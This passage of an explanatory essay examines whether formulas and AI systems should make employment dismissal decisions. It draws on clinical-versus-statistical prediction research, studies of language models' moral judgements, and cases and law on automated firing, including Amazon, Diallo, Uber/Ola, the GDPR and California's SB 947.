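Still, he warned against accepting a decision because "the computer says so". He gave the example of a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when it has only identified the fifth of the workforce with the least seniority. He also did not think a human override was always desirable. If computers drove more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people overrode them, there would be a moral case for removing the override.

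Moor's only permanent prohibition was that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values ought to be, or which should take priority. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that the prohibition is impossible to keep, because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions. The office's scoring formula supports her argument. Attendance has a weight of 0.3 and accuracy a weight of 0.1, so being at one's desk counts for more than getting claims right. A person who picked those weights would have set a priority, perhaps without noticing, but if an algorithm fitted them to old records, the firm adopted a priority that nobody had picked.

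### Formulas against experts

Researchers had already written extensively about Moor's question. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist and therapist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the information in her head, while in the statistical method, somebody applies a formula fixed beforehand. Meehl found about 20 studies, on matters such as success at college, parole violations and recovery from mental illness. The formula did about as well as the experts or better in all but one.

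In one of these studies, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of first-year university students after interviewing them and seeing their school grades, several test results and a personal statement. A formula that used only school grades and one test was more accurate than 11 of the counsellors.

Later research broadly confirmed the pattern. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two performed about equally well. Formulas still outperformed more experienced experts, and their advantage was larger when the experts had interview material.

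Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, showed that even a crude formula can predict better than human judges. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he examined formulas whose weights nobody had fitted to the data. The simplest puts the measures on a common scale and adds them with equal weights. Among graduate students at the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. An equal-weight formula had a correlation of 0.48. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee, because the applicants it had rated lowest never became students, and leaving them out makes its ratings look less informative than they were. But the gap is large, and Dawes found similar results elsewhere.

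He thought people are good at knowing which facts to look at and whether each counts for or against, but bad at combining them. If so, calculation still depends on human judgement to choose what goes into the formula. In the handler's case, the mistake happened at that step, when somebody at the office failed to adjust the target for days absent.

A formula's main advantage is that it gives the same answer to the same case every time. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use the word *noise*, also the title of their book, for unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be identical. They describe an insurance company that gave several of its professionals the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent in the premium they set. The typical difference was 55 per cent, and among claims adjusters it was 43 per cent. Error in a set of predictions has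 two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose several managers each predict how many claims a claims handler will close in April. Their predictions are right on average, with a standard deviation of 60 claims around the true number. A formula always predicts 40 too few. The managers' average squared error is 60², or 3,600, and the formula's is 40², or 1,600, so the formula is more accurate by this measure even though it is wrong every time. Employees may reasonably also care about who is affected by the errors. The managers overestimate some people and underestimate others, but if the formula predicts 40 too few for every parent of a sick child, it disadvantages the same group year after year.

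All this evidence is about predictions, which can eventually be checked against what happens. A firm that wanted the best prediction of whether the handler will recover her pace would be foolish to ignore a tested formula. But whether the firm owes her another month if she probably won't recover is a moral question, and neither Meehl's studies nor Grove's tested anything like it. The two questions are easy to confuse, because a manager who says "I don't think she deserves to go" may be making a forecast, expressing a moral view, or both.

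### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data, but anyone can see that he will stay at home.

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) reviewed studies in which experts saw a formula's conclusion and were free to depart from it. The experts identified too many exceptions and would generally have done at least as well by following the formula. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found something similar at 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service staff. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with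 workers who left sooner.

In an example with invented numbers, a formula predicts whether each of 1,000 struggling handlers will recover. Twenty of them have a true broken leg, and the formula gets all of these wrong. It is right for 80 per cent of the other 980, or 784 people.

| What the manager does | Times she overrules | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Never overrules the formula | 0 | 784 |
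| Overrules it only for the 20 true exceptions | 20 | 804 |
| Also overrules it for 130 handlers who merely seem special | 150 | 726 |

When the manager overrules the formula for the 130 handlers who only seem special, she spoils 104 correct predictions and fixes 26 wrong ones. If she treated more than about 33 ordinary handlers as exceptions, she would do worse than a manager who never intervened. Her best policy is to overrule the formula only when, given what she knows, it is more likely to be wrong than right.

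The hospital stay comes close to a true broken-leg case. The manager can verify it, it explains the six missing days, and its effect should end when the boy comes home. An impression that the handler has "the right attitude" has none of these features. But children fall ill fairly often, so the office can account for such absences in the formula, for instance by measuring output against days present, rather than rely on the manager to notice each time. A formula can include other regular exceptions too. Judgement is hardest to replace for exceptions nobody has met before, which are also the cases with the least evidence about how well people judge.

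The studies count it as a mistake whenever someone overrules a prediction that turns out to be right. That is too harsh when the person had a reason other than doubting the prediction. For example, a manager may agree that a handler will probably not recover, but keep her because she has given the firm ten good years. The manager was not trying to improve the forecast, so she has not wrongly treated the handler as an exception to it.

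### Judging a person by the record of others

Suppose that of 100 earlier handlers with figures like hers, 70 never regained their pace. A program fitted to those records gives the handler a 30 per cent chance of recovery. She may well object that she isn't one of those 70 people and that the firm ought to judge her on what she has done herself. Reuben Binns, a computing researcher at Oxford, developed this complaint in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) under the name of *individual justice*, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. In outline:

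1. A person is entitled to a decision on the merits of her own case.
2. A statistical score depends on how other people with similar recorded features turned out.
3. So a decision that rests on the score alone denies her something she is entitled to.
4. Only human judgement can supply it, so a person must take part in the decision.

Frederick Schauer, the legal scholar who wrote about Hart's park, had already replied to this in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued that judgements that seem to be about one individual also rest on generalisations. A manager who reasons that the handler had two good years and will therefore recover is relying on what she has seen other employees do. The program's use of generalisations is therefore no reason to prefer her judgement.

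Schauer's reply shows that a person cannot judge without generalising, but part of the complaint still holds. The manager can consider a feature that no earlier case had, and can ask the handler whether the generalisation applies to her. Predicting what someone will do also differs from judging what she deserves. The slow recovery of 70 strangers is evidence about April, but a firm that dismissed the handler for poor conduct on that basis would be blaming her for how slowly other people recovered.

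Individual treatment can also be inconsistent. The office kept another handler after his slump last year. If managers assess every case without looking at earlier ones, they cannot tell that they were kinder to him than to her. She probably wants managers both to consider her circumstances and to compare her case with his.

This dispute applies less clearly to language models than to scoring programs, because language models can take account of a written note about one person. Researchers have therefore begun to test the models' moral judgements directly.

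### Agreement with other people

A machine's moral judgements can match most people's opinions, be consistent with one another, or be right, and none of these guarantees the others. A program that dismissed every handler who missed her target would be consistent, but some of its dismissals could be wrong. In a town where most people thought mothers shouldn't work, a program that copied majority opinion would match the residents' views and treat the handler unjustly.

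Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, learned to predict people's moral opinions from short descriptions. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that they trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements, mostly from educated white Americans doing paid online tasks. Delphi classed "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong. On examples it had not seen, its verdicts matched the annotators' judgements 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4.

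That gap is partly due to Delphi's training on judgements from the same collection. The older GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent without examples and 82.8 per cent after seeing some. In learning to match its annotators' judgements, Delphi also picked up their limits. It labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive. Jiang and colleagues also gave it 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", pairing each of 38 human rights with each of 213 groups of people. Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them, and about 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements used "should have" instead of "have", the overall figure fell to 0.2 per cent, perhaps because more people deny that the poor have certain rights than deny that they should have them.

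An early public version of Delphi produced stranger results. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it labelled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay and spending $15 billion wasteful. Jiang and colleagues say Delphi describes certain people's opinions and is not ready to guide everyday moral decisions.

In other experiments, people rate a machine's advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) first compared a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements with ordinary people's, and raters preferred the model's. They then compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts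 in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

The word "perceived" in the title matters because raters judged only how good the advice seemed, and nobody followed it to see what happened. Style may account for part of the preference. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues this about an earlier experiment, in which people compared GPT-4's answers with those of undergraduates. The objection is weaker for the comparison with Appiah, who is harder to outwrite than an undergraduate. The result still removes one simple reason for keeping machines out of moral questions, that their advice would strike people as crude.

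### Consistency under rewording

Some models would answer "no" whether a manager asked about dismissing the handler or about keeping her. A manager who asks only about dismissal will take the "no" as advice to keep the handler.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found this pattern in four studies. The first gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models had a stronger *omission bias*, favouring doing nothing over acting more often than the people did. In the second study, with 474 participants, most models also tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was worded, while people did not. Both biases also appeared in a third study, which used everyday problems from the online forum Reddit. A comparison of models before and after the final stages of training suggested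 that the biases come from turning a language model into a chatbot.

A bias towards inaction would often protect an employee, because dismissing her is an action. It would protect her less if the firm's system sent the dismissal letter automatically unless somebody stopped it.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could shift models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about how closely models agree with people do not hold. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models leaned towards answering "no", even where "no" meant agreement, though the models it tested are now old.

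Newer models still have the problem, but it can now be measured more precisely. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 moral dilemmas. He noted that a model's "no" may reflect a verdict, a preference for the word "no", or a preference for whichever option comes last, and he varied these separately. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, the form of the question shifted the answers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning by 0.91. Of this, 0.70 was towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last.

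GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, looked almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question. When he also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, he found a bias of 0.42 towards an affirmative verdict, whichever course of action the question asked about. More reasoning reduced some of these effects but not others.

Huang also asked the models to say in their own words what they would do, and had two other models record the decision. In 97.5 per cent of about 23,000 answers, both found a clear commitment, and they never recorded opposite decisions. These written decisions also agreed well with the models' numerical ratings of the same options, with a typical correlation of 0.87. So the models had fairly stable leanings on these dilemmas, which the yes-or-no format distorted. An employer who wants a model's advice on a dismissal would do much better to ask for a written recommendation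 than for a yes-or-no answer. However, the dilemmas were well known and their text never changed, so it is unclear how stable the leanings would be if the facts of a case varied slightly.

Consistency also has to hold across different choices. If someone thinks cruelty is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than irreverence, she should think cruelty is worse than irreverence. Logicians call this *transitivity*, and choices that lack it can't all follow from a ranking of wrongs. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested for transitivity in GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and Grok. Each model repeatedly read short descriptions of two wrongs that violated different moral principles, and chose the worse one. The descriptions varied across six levels of severity and were presented in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices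 for each model and 60 in all.

| What the choices had to fit | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time for every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90 per cent of the time | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of several rankings | 13 of 60 |

The models' choices have a good deal of structure, more than the results first suggest. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and if a coin toss decided each pair, only about one set of choices in 400 would fit a single ranking. But the structure is fragile, because in 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which option came first changed the ranking or the way it broke down. Grok treated violations of one principle as the worst of the seven in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

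When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models had a clear ranking. These four rankings were similar, and close to the usual human one at the top and bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, however, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. Anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that these models shared humanity's moral priorities, but the handler would receive a single answer to one question rather than an average.

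These figures come from each model's immediate preference, so the models might do better if they reasoned first. Order and wording also affect people's moral choices, and no manager has been tested this thoroughly.

### Being right

Moral questions have no answer key, so correctness is much harder to test than agreement or consistency. One substitute is to score models' answers against professional philosophers' lists of what a good answer should take into account. The MoReBench benchmark did this for 1,000 dilemmas, with disappointing results.

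In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the test underrated the models. The philosophers had to list relevant considerations, but the models had to write an open-ended answer, and a sensible answer does not mention everything. When Zhu and Lazar gave models the philosophers' task on 100 of the dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers had listed, whereas their open-ended answers had scored only 68 to 72 per cent. Points that only the models raised also outnumbered points that only the philosophers raised by more than two to one.

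The finding is good evidence that models can identify what matters in a described case, but weaker evidence that they can weigh it. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' points, nearly as many as the leading models, but its open-ended answers scored 54. Evidently a system can list the right considerations without being able to use them well. Zhu and Lazar also cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. A score against philosophers' lists also still measures agreement, though with experts this time.

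Researchers can partly test a form of Cantwell Smith's worry here. Haas and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for the right reasons). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes their "facsimile problem", that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. Sensitivity to the order of the options looks like a symptom of this, because no one could offer that order as a reason for an answer. Removing such quirks would not be enough, because a model that always favoured the employer would also give the same answer however the question was worded. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general point in the title of their article, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

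The result about lists is probably the most useful one for the claims manager. A model could list points she might overlook, such as the colleagues who took on extra work or leave that the handler was entitled to but never requested, and she could check each point herself. The model's verdict deserves much less trust than its list, particularly if it is a single word.

Most of these experiments also require an answer. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), models sometimes declined to choose because they had no moral preferences of their own, and the researchers told them to pick an option anyway. A manager who is unsure about the handler can ask her a question before deciding.

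## Automated dismissal in practice and in law

Many legal systems already require a manager to hear the handler's side before deciding. Under the International Labour Organization's Termination of Employment Convention (1982), an employer needs a valid reason to dismiss a worker, connected with her ability, her conduct or the needs of the business. Before dismissing her for poor work, the employer must normally let her answer the criticism. Fewer than 40 countries have ratified the convention, but many others have similar rules. The United States mostly doesn't. In California and almost every other state, employers can generally dismiss people "at will", meaning for any reason or none, except an illegal reason such as race.

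### What a fair dismissal requires

A fair dismissal has roughly six requirements, and a productivity metric can meet some better than others. The table applies them to the claims handler.

| Requirement | What a metric can supply | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A valid reason | Her output was below target | Whether one bad month shows that she can't do the job |
| Evidence | 260 claims, 14 days present | Why she was away, and whether the figures are accurate |
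| A hearing | Figures for her to answer | Her answer |
| Attention to mitigating facts | Facts with a column in the table, such as length of service | The hospital |
| Proportion | What the office did about similar figures before | Whether a warning or a lighter month would be enough |
| A decent way of telling her | Nothing | Somebody who can explain the decision and take her questions |

A metric is most useful as evidence. It is probably more reliable than a supervisor's memory of who worked hard in a given month, and it can reveal when a manager warns one slow handler and dismisses another. Recording more data would also capture some of the mitigating facts.

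A language model could conduct part of the hearing by prompting the handler to explain why her output fell and adding her answer to her file. But a hearing also gives her a chance to change the decision, and she loses that chance if the scoring program doesn't use her answer.

### Amazon's warehouses and delivery drivers

Management software is now common. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90 per cent of American managers said their firm had at least one such tool, against 79 per cent in Europe and 40 per cent in Japan. The survey also counted tools that only give instructions, so it doesn't show how often software dismisses workers. The evidence on automated dismissal consists mostly of individual cases.

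The best-known cases of automated dismissal come from Amazon. In 2019, Colin Lecher reported in The Verge on a letter from an Amazon lawyer describing how a Baltimore warehouse dealt with slow workers. Scanners recorded each worker's pace and "time off task", meaning time without a scan. According to the lawyer, the system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. The warehouse dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity between August 2017 and September 2018. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system, and later denied that it dismissed anyone automatically. The lawyer and the company may have been describing the same procedure, in which a dismissal took effect unless a supervisor stopped it.

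A gap between a warehouse worker's scans doesn't show whether the worker was chatting, looking for a scanner that worked or walking to a distant toilet. A California law bars employers from punishing warehouse workers for missing quotas that keep them from taking breaks or using the bathroom (Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, *SB 947*, 2026). In 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million under this law for failing to tell workers at two warehouses what their quotas were. Amazon disputed the fine and said it had no fixed quotas.

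Amazon also pays people to deliver parcels in their own cars through an app called Flex. Spencer Soper reported in Bloomberg in 2021 that software rated these drivers and closed their accounts by automated email, with little human involvement. Stephen Normandin, a 63-year-old army veteran in Phoenix, lost his account after nearly four years. He said the system had penalised him for parcels he couldn't deliver because apartment complexes had locked their gates. Neddra Lira, a driver in Texas, returned her parcels to the depot after finding a nail in her tyre. Her rating fell, and she eventually lost her account. Taking the dispute to arbitration would have cost her $200.

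In both cases the system had correctly recorded that parcels did not arrive, but it had no record of the gate or the nail. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) mentions a similar failure, in which drivers lost their bonuses because cameras in a company's delivery vans marked them down when other cars cut in front of them. Amazon called the Flex drivers' complaints anecdotal. Reporters do look for the worst cases, and nobody outside the company knows what share of its deactivations were mistaken.

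Soper's sources said that Amazon knew the software would make mistakes but found it cheaper to accept them than to pay people to investigate. As an invented example, suppose a company's system flags 1,000 workers for dismissal, and 100 of them don't deserve it. Investigating all 1,000 cases at $40 each would cost $40,000. Replacing a worker costs $200, so keeping the 100 would save $20,000. The company is therefore $20,000 better off if it investigates nobody, and 100 people lose their income. It could know how often its software fails and still have no financial reason to add a human check.

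### Ibrahim Diallo's key card

In 2018 the software developer Ibrahim Diallo published an account of his dismissal, *The Machine Fired Me*. He was eight months into a three-year contract when his key card stopped working. He then lost access to one computer system after another, until security guards escorted him out of the building. His manager and a director wanted him to stay, but they couldn't find out who had dismissed him or stop the process.

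It took three weeks to trace the cause. The company had laid off Diallo's previous manager, who then did not renew Diallo's contract in a new personnel system. When the record lapsed, the software sent orders to disable his card and accounts, and each order set off the next. Diallo got his job back but lost three weeks' pay, and he soon left for another company.

People often tell this story as a warning about AI, but one can also use it to argue for more AI:

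1. The software that locked Diallo out followed a fixed sequence of steps and weighed no evidence.
2. There was plenty of evidence of a mistake. He came to work every day, he had unfinished tasks, and his manager was asking for him back.
3. A present-day AI system with access to all this would probably notice the contradiction and ask somebody before going on.
4. So better AI would have saved him.

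Premise 3 is plausible, because a language model that can read emails and personnel records can detect that something is wrong without a rule about lapsed contracts. But Diallo's manager and director had also noticed the problem, and they could not stop it because they lacked either the authority or the technical means to cancel an order once the system had issued it. A more capable system would have helped only if the company had let it halt the process, and the company could have given the director the same power.

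His case also differs from the handler's because nobody who knew the facts thought he should be dismissed. It is good evidence that companies should make automated dismissals easy to reverse, but it is little evidence of whether software can judge a case on which decent managers would disagree.

### Uber, Ola and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has regulated automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person bring in a human, state their view and contest the decision.

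Several drivers in Britain and Portugal sued under this article after Uber closed their accounts on suspicion of fraud. They brought the case in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters. Losing an income is obviously a serious effect, so much of the case depended on whether the decisions were "solely" automated. Uber said that members of its risk team had reviewed the evidence and made the decisions. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human part in several of the decisions was "not much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not shown that its reviewers had the knowledge to assess the software's output. Its messages had also accused the drivers in such general terms that they could hardly defend themselves.

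The same court ruled on the same day against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Ola's software gave drivers a score for how likely they were to commit fraud, and a profile that affected which rides they received. The court treated both as automated decisions that Ola had to explain. Both companies had argued that they needed to protect trade secrets, but the court did not accept this as a sufficient reason to withhold information from drivers.

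Whether a person's involvement counts therefore depends on what the person knows and does. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* cites a similar view from the Spanish Data Protection Agency, which wants the reviewers' qualifications and diligence taken into account.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice widened Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decision. The court saw that this could leave her with no remedy, because the bank couldn't explain the score. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a software company that sells employee scores may be making decisions about those employees, even if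 a manager at each client signs the dismissal letters.

A further ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because she failed an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A useful explanation for the claims handler would be that her score of 0.70 was below 0.75 because six days' absence counted twice.

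Suppose the insurance office were in Europe and its program sent dismissal letters after ten days unless a personnel officer stopped them. If the officer had an hour to review sixty letters, a court could well find that her role was symbolic. If she read each file, phoned the handler and regularly stopped letters, Article 22 probably wouldn't apply, although ordinary dismissal law still would.

### New EU rules for platforms and employers

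The Platform Work Directive (2024) goes further than the GDPR for people who find work through apps. According to Punto Informatico's *Gig economy* (2026), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can demand an explanation and a human review. The people who oversee a platform's software must have the training and authority to overrule it, and the directive protects them from punishment for doing so. These rules cover genuinely self-employed workers as well as employees, so they would apply to someone in Normandin's position.

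The directive also covers who counts as an employee. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that if the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is its employee, regardless of the contract's wording. The platform must then prove otherwise. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a European Commission estimate that platforms wrongly classify about one in five of their workers as self-employed.

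Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, while Germany and seven others had not published a draft. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that about half of the remaining 24 countries were debating legislation. Until a country passes a law, its workers usually can't enforce the directive against a private company. The Commission can take late governments to court, which can lead to fines. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting, hoping the EU will weaken the directive as employers' groups have requested.

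The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employers too. It classes AI systems as "high-risk" if employers use them to decide on promotion or dismissal, to monitor and evaluate staff, or to allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits. Developers must test and document these systems and design them so that people can oversee them. Employers must tell workers about a system before using it and assign competent people to oversee it. An employee seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it.

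Unlike the Platform Work Directive, the AI Act doesn't require a human to make the dismissal decision. Its rules for employment are also not yet in force. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Austria* describes how the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed many deadlines for high-risk systems. The deadline for employment moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

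On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text. If the claims handler worked in California, the Act would apply to her as follows.

1. *Covered software.* The act covers software that uses statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the output assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. The office's scoring program almost certainly qualifies if an algorithm fitted its weights. If a manager chose them and typed them into a spreadsheet, the office might argue that the program is a "calculator", which the act exempts.
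2. *Sole reliance.* If the program dismisses her with no person involved, the office breaks the law.
3. *Primary reliance.* If a manager dismisses her mainly because of the score, a human must first corroborate the decision.
4. *Failed corroboration.* If the reviewer can't corroborate the score, or finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the office may not use it to dismiss her.
5. *Notice.* When the office tells her the decision, it must also give her a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must state that the office relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the result, and must name somebody she can contact.
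6. *Her data.* If she asks, the office must describe the data about her that the system used.

The effect on her job depends mostly on how the reviewer corroborates the score. The reviewer may use personnel files, colleagues' reviews or interviews, or only the data that produced the score. A reviewer who checks the 260 claims and the 14 days will find both figures correct and may stop there. A more curious reviewer will ask about the six missing days and conclude that the score is misleading. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives a similar example, in which software flags someone for chronic absence and a human finds that she is on protected leave. The act would then prevent the employer from using the software's output. But it doesn't require the reviewer to look beyond the table or talk to the handler, and a reviewer inclined to trust the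 software might do neither.

The act also regulates how the office uses the score but doesn't require the dismissal to be fair. Nobody has to consider whether a warning would be enough. Because employment is at will, the manager could set the score aside and dismiss the handler anyway. The handler's better protection may be California's older family leave law, which lets many employees take up to 12 weeks off to care for a seriously ill child and sue an employer who punishes them for doing so.

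The line between primarily relying on a system and merely using it is also unclear. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the act never defines "primarily relies", and courts will probably have to settle its meaning. A manager who looks at the score, reads the file for ten minutes and agrees with the score could describe her decision either way. The act partly makes up for this by shifting the burden of proof to the employer, which favours workers because the employer has the records. Once an official shows that an employer used such a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

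California's "primarily" resembles the European court's "draws strongly", but the consequences differ. A European employer can make a decision that falls under Article 22 only if one of the exceptions applies, while a Californian employer can go ahead once a human has corroborated the result.

SB 947 would probably not have helped Diallo. The software that locked him out was carrying out a dismissal it treated as already complete, and the act expressly exempts "identity and access management tools", the kind of software that disables key cards and accounts.

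### What legislators removed

Newsom had vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. SB 947 started out narrower, and legislators narrowed it further before it passed.

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Human check after primary reliance | Review using evaluations, files and other records | Independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly from the system's own data |
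| Data on request | 12 months of data | 12 months of data | A description of the data |

The June version also banned employers from predicting workers' behaviour, beliefs or intentions to make employment decisions. The signed version bans such predictions only where an employer punishes workers for exercising their legal rights. An office may therefore still act on a forecast that the handler has a 30 per cent chance of regaining her pace, if somebody corroborates it. It is hard to see how anyone could corroborate a forecast about April while it is still March, except by checking the program's arithmetic.

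Gig workers lost the most from the cuts. No clause in the act names them, although an article in the National Law Review (2026) describes a "specific carveout" for them. Legislators replaced "worker", which had included independent contractors, with "employee", and removed most references to "deactivation", the closing of an app worker's account. The word remains in the clause on the burden of proof, apparently by oversight. A driver could still argue that a company has wrongly classified her as a contractor, because the act defines employing someone broadly as to "engage, suffer, or permit to work". Unless that argument succeeds, the act does not cover people such as the Flex drivers, who have some of the best-documented complaints about dismissal by software.

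Enforcement is also weak. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an early draft let workers sue for damages. Under the final act, only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can bring cases directly, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. Workers may be able to seek such penalties on California's behalf under the state's Private Attorneys General Act. They can't recover lost wages or damages for distress under SB 947, according to the National Law Review article on the carveout. A federal bill would let workers sue for their losses or for up to $20,000 per violation, and twice that for wilful or repeated violations, but it has little support in Congress.

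In the earlier example, the company saved $20,000 by investigating none of the 1,000 flagged workers. If SB 947 covered those workers and each dismissal counted as one violation, penalties of $500 each would total $500,000. The company would therefore have a financial reason to investigate if it expected to be penalised for more than 4 per cent of the dismissals. That rate is possible, and punitive damages and legal fees could add to the amount it owed. But workers would have to know enough to complain, and the employer that skipped the review is also the one that should notify them.

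### Employers' objections and unions' support

Newsom said he vetoed SB 7 because it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on firms with even the most innocuous tools. He also objected to its ban on using customer ratings as the main input, because ratings can help a firm reward good employees. Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom first wanted to see how well forthcoming state privacy regulations dealt with the problem. SB 947 dropped both the notice before use and the ban on ratings.

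The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups still opposed the bill in June. They argued that it covered low-risk tools, that small firms would face expensive lawsuits over any mistake, and that it would discourage software that can reduce bias in decisions about staff. Uber and Lyft also registered opposition, as did associations of cities, counties and school administrators, which are also employers. Later amendments addressed some of these complaints, particularly by weakening the investigation requirement and excluding contractors.

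Managers are less consistent than formulas, so the objection about bias deserves more weight than unions tend to give it. SB 947 allows formulas but adds a human reviewer, who can only block a dismissal that the software supports. If the reviewer finds excuses only for people she likes, one worker could be dismissed and another kept on with the same score. An employer can reduce this risk by recording the reviewer's reasons and comparing them across cases, but the act doesn't require that.

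On the other side, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) called SB 947 and its companion bills a way "to ensure human control over this technology". The journalist Khari Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and that he signed seven. The act also benefits unions themselves by giving them something to bargain with, because a collective agreement can waive it if the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management in other ways.

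Workers' complaints about metrics don't depend on union politics, though. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that because her voice is hoarse, she struggles with software that scores her empathy. A supervisor who listened to a few of her calls could probably tell hoarseness from indifference.

While campaigning for SB 7, Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, said "Bosses should have souls," according to BenefitsPRO (2025). SB 947 requires much less. A reviewer can comply by comparing two columns of figures, without knowing or caring that the handler's son was in hospital.

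## Empathy and whether a decision-maker needs it

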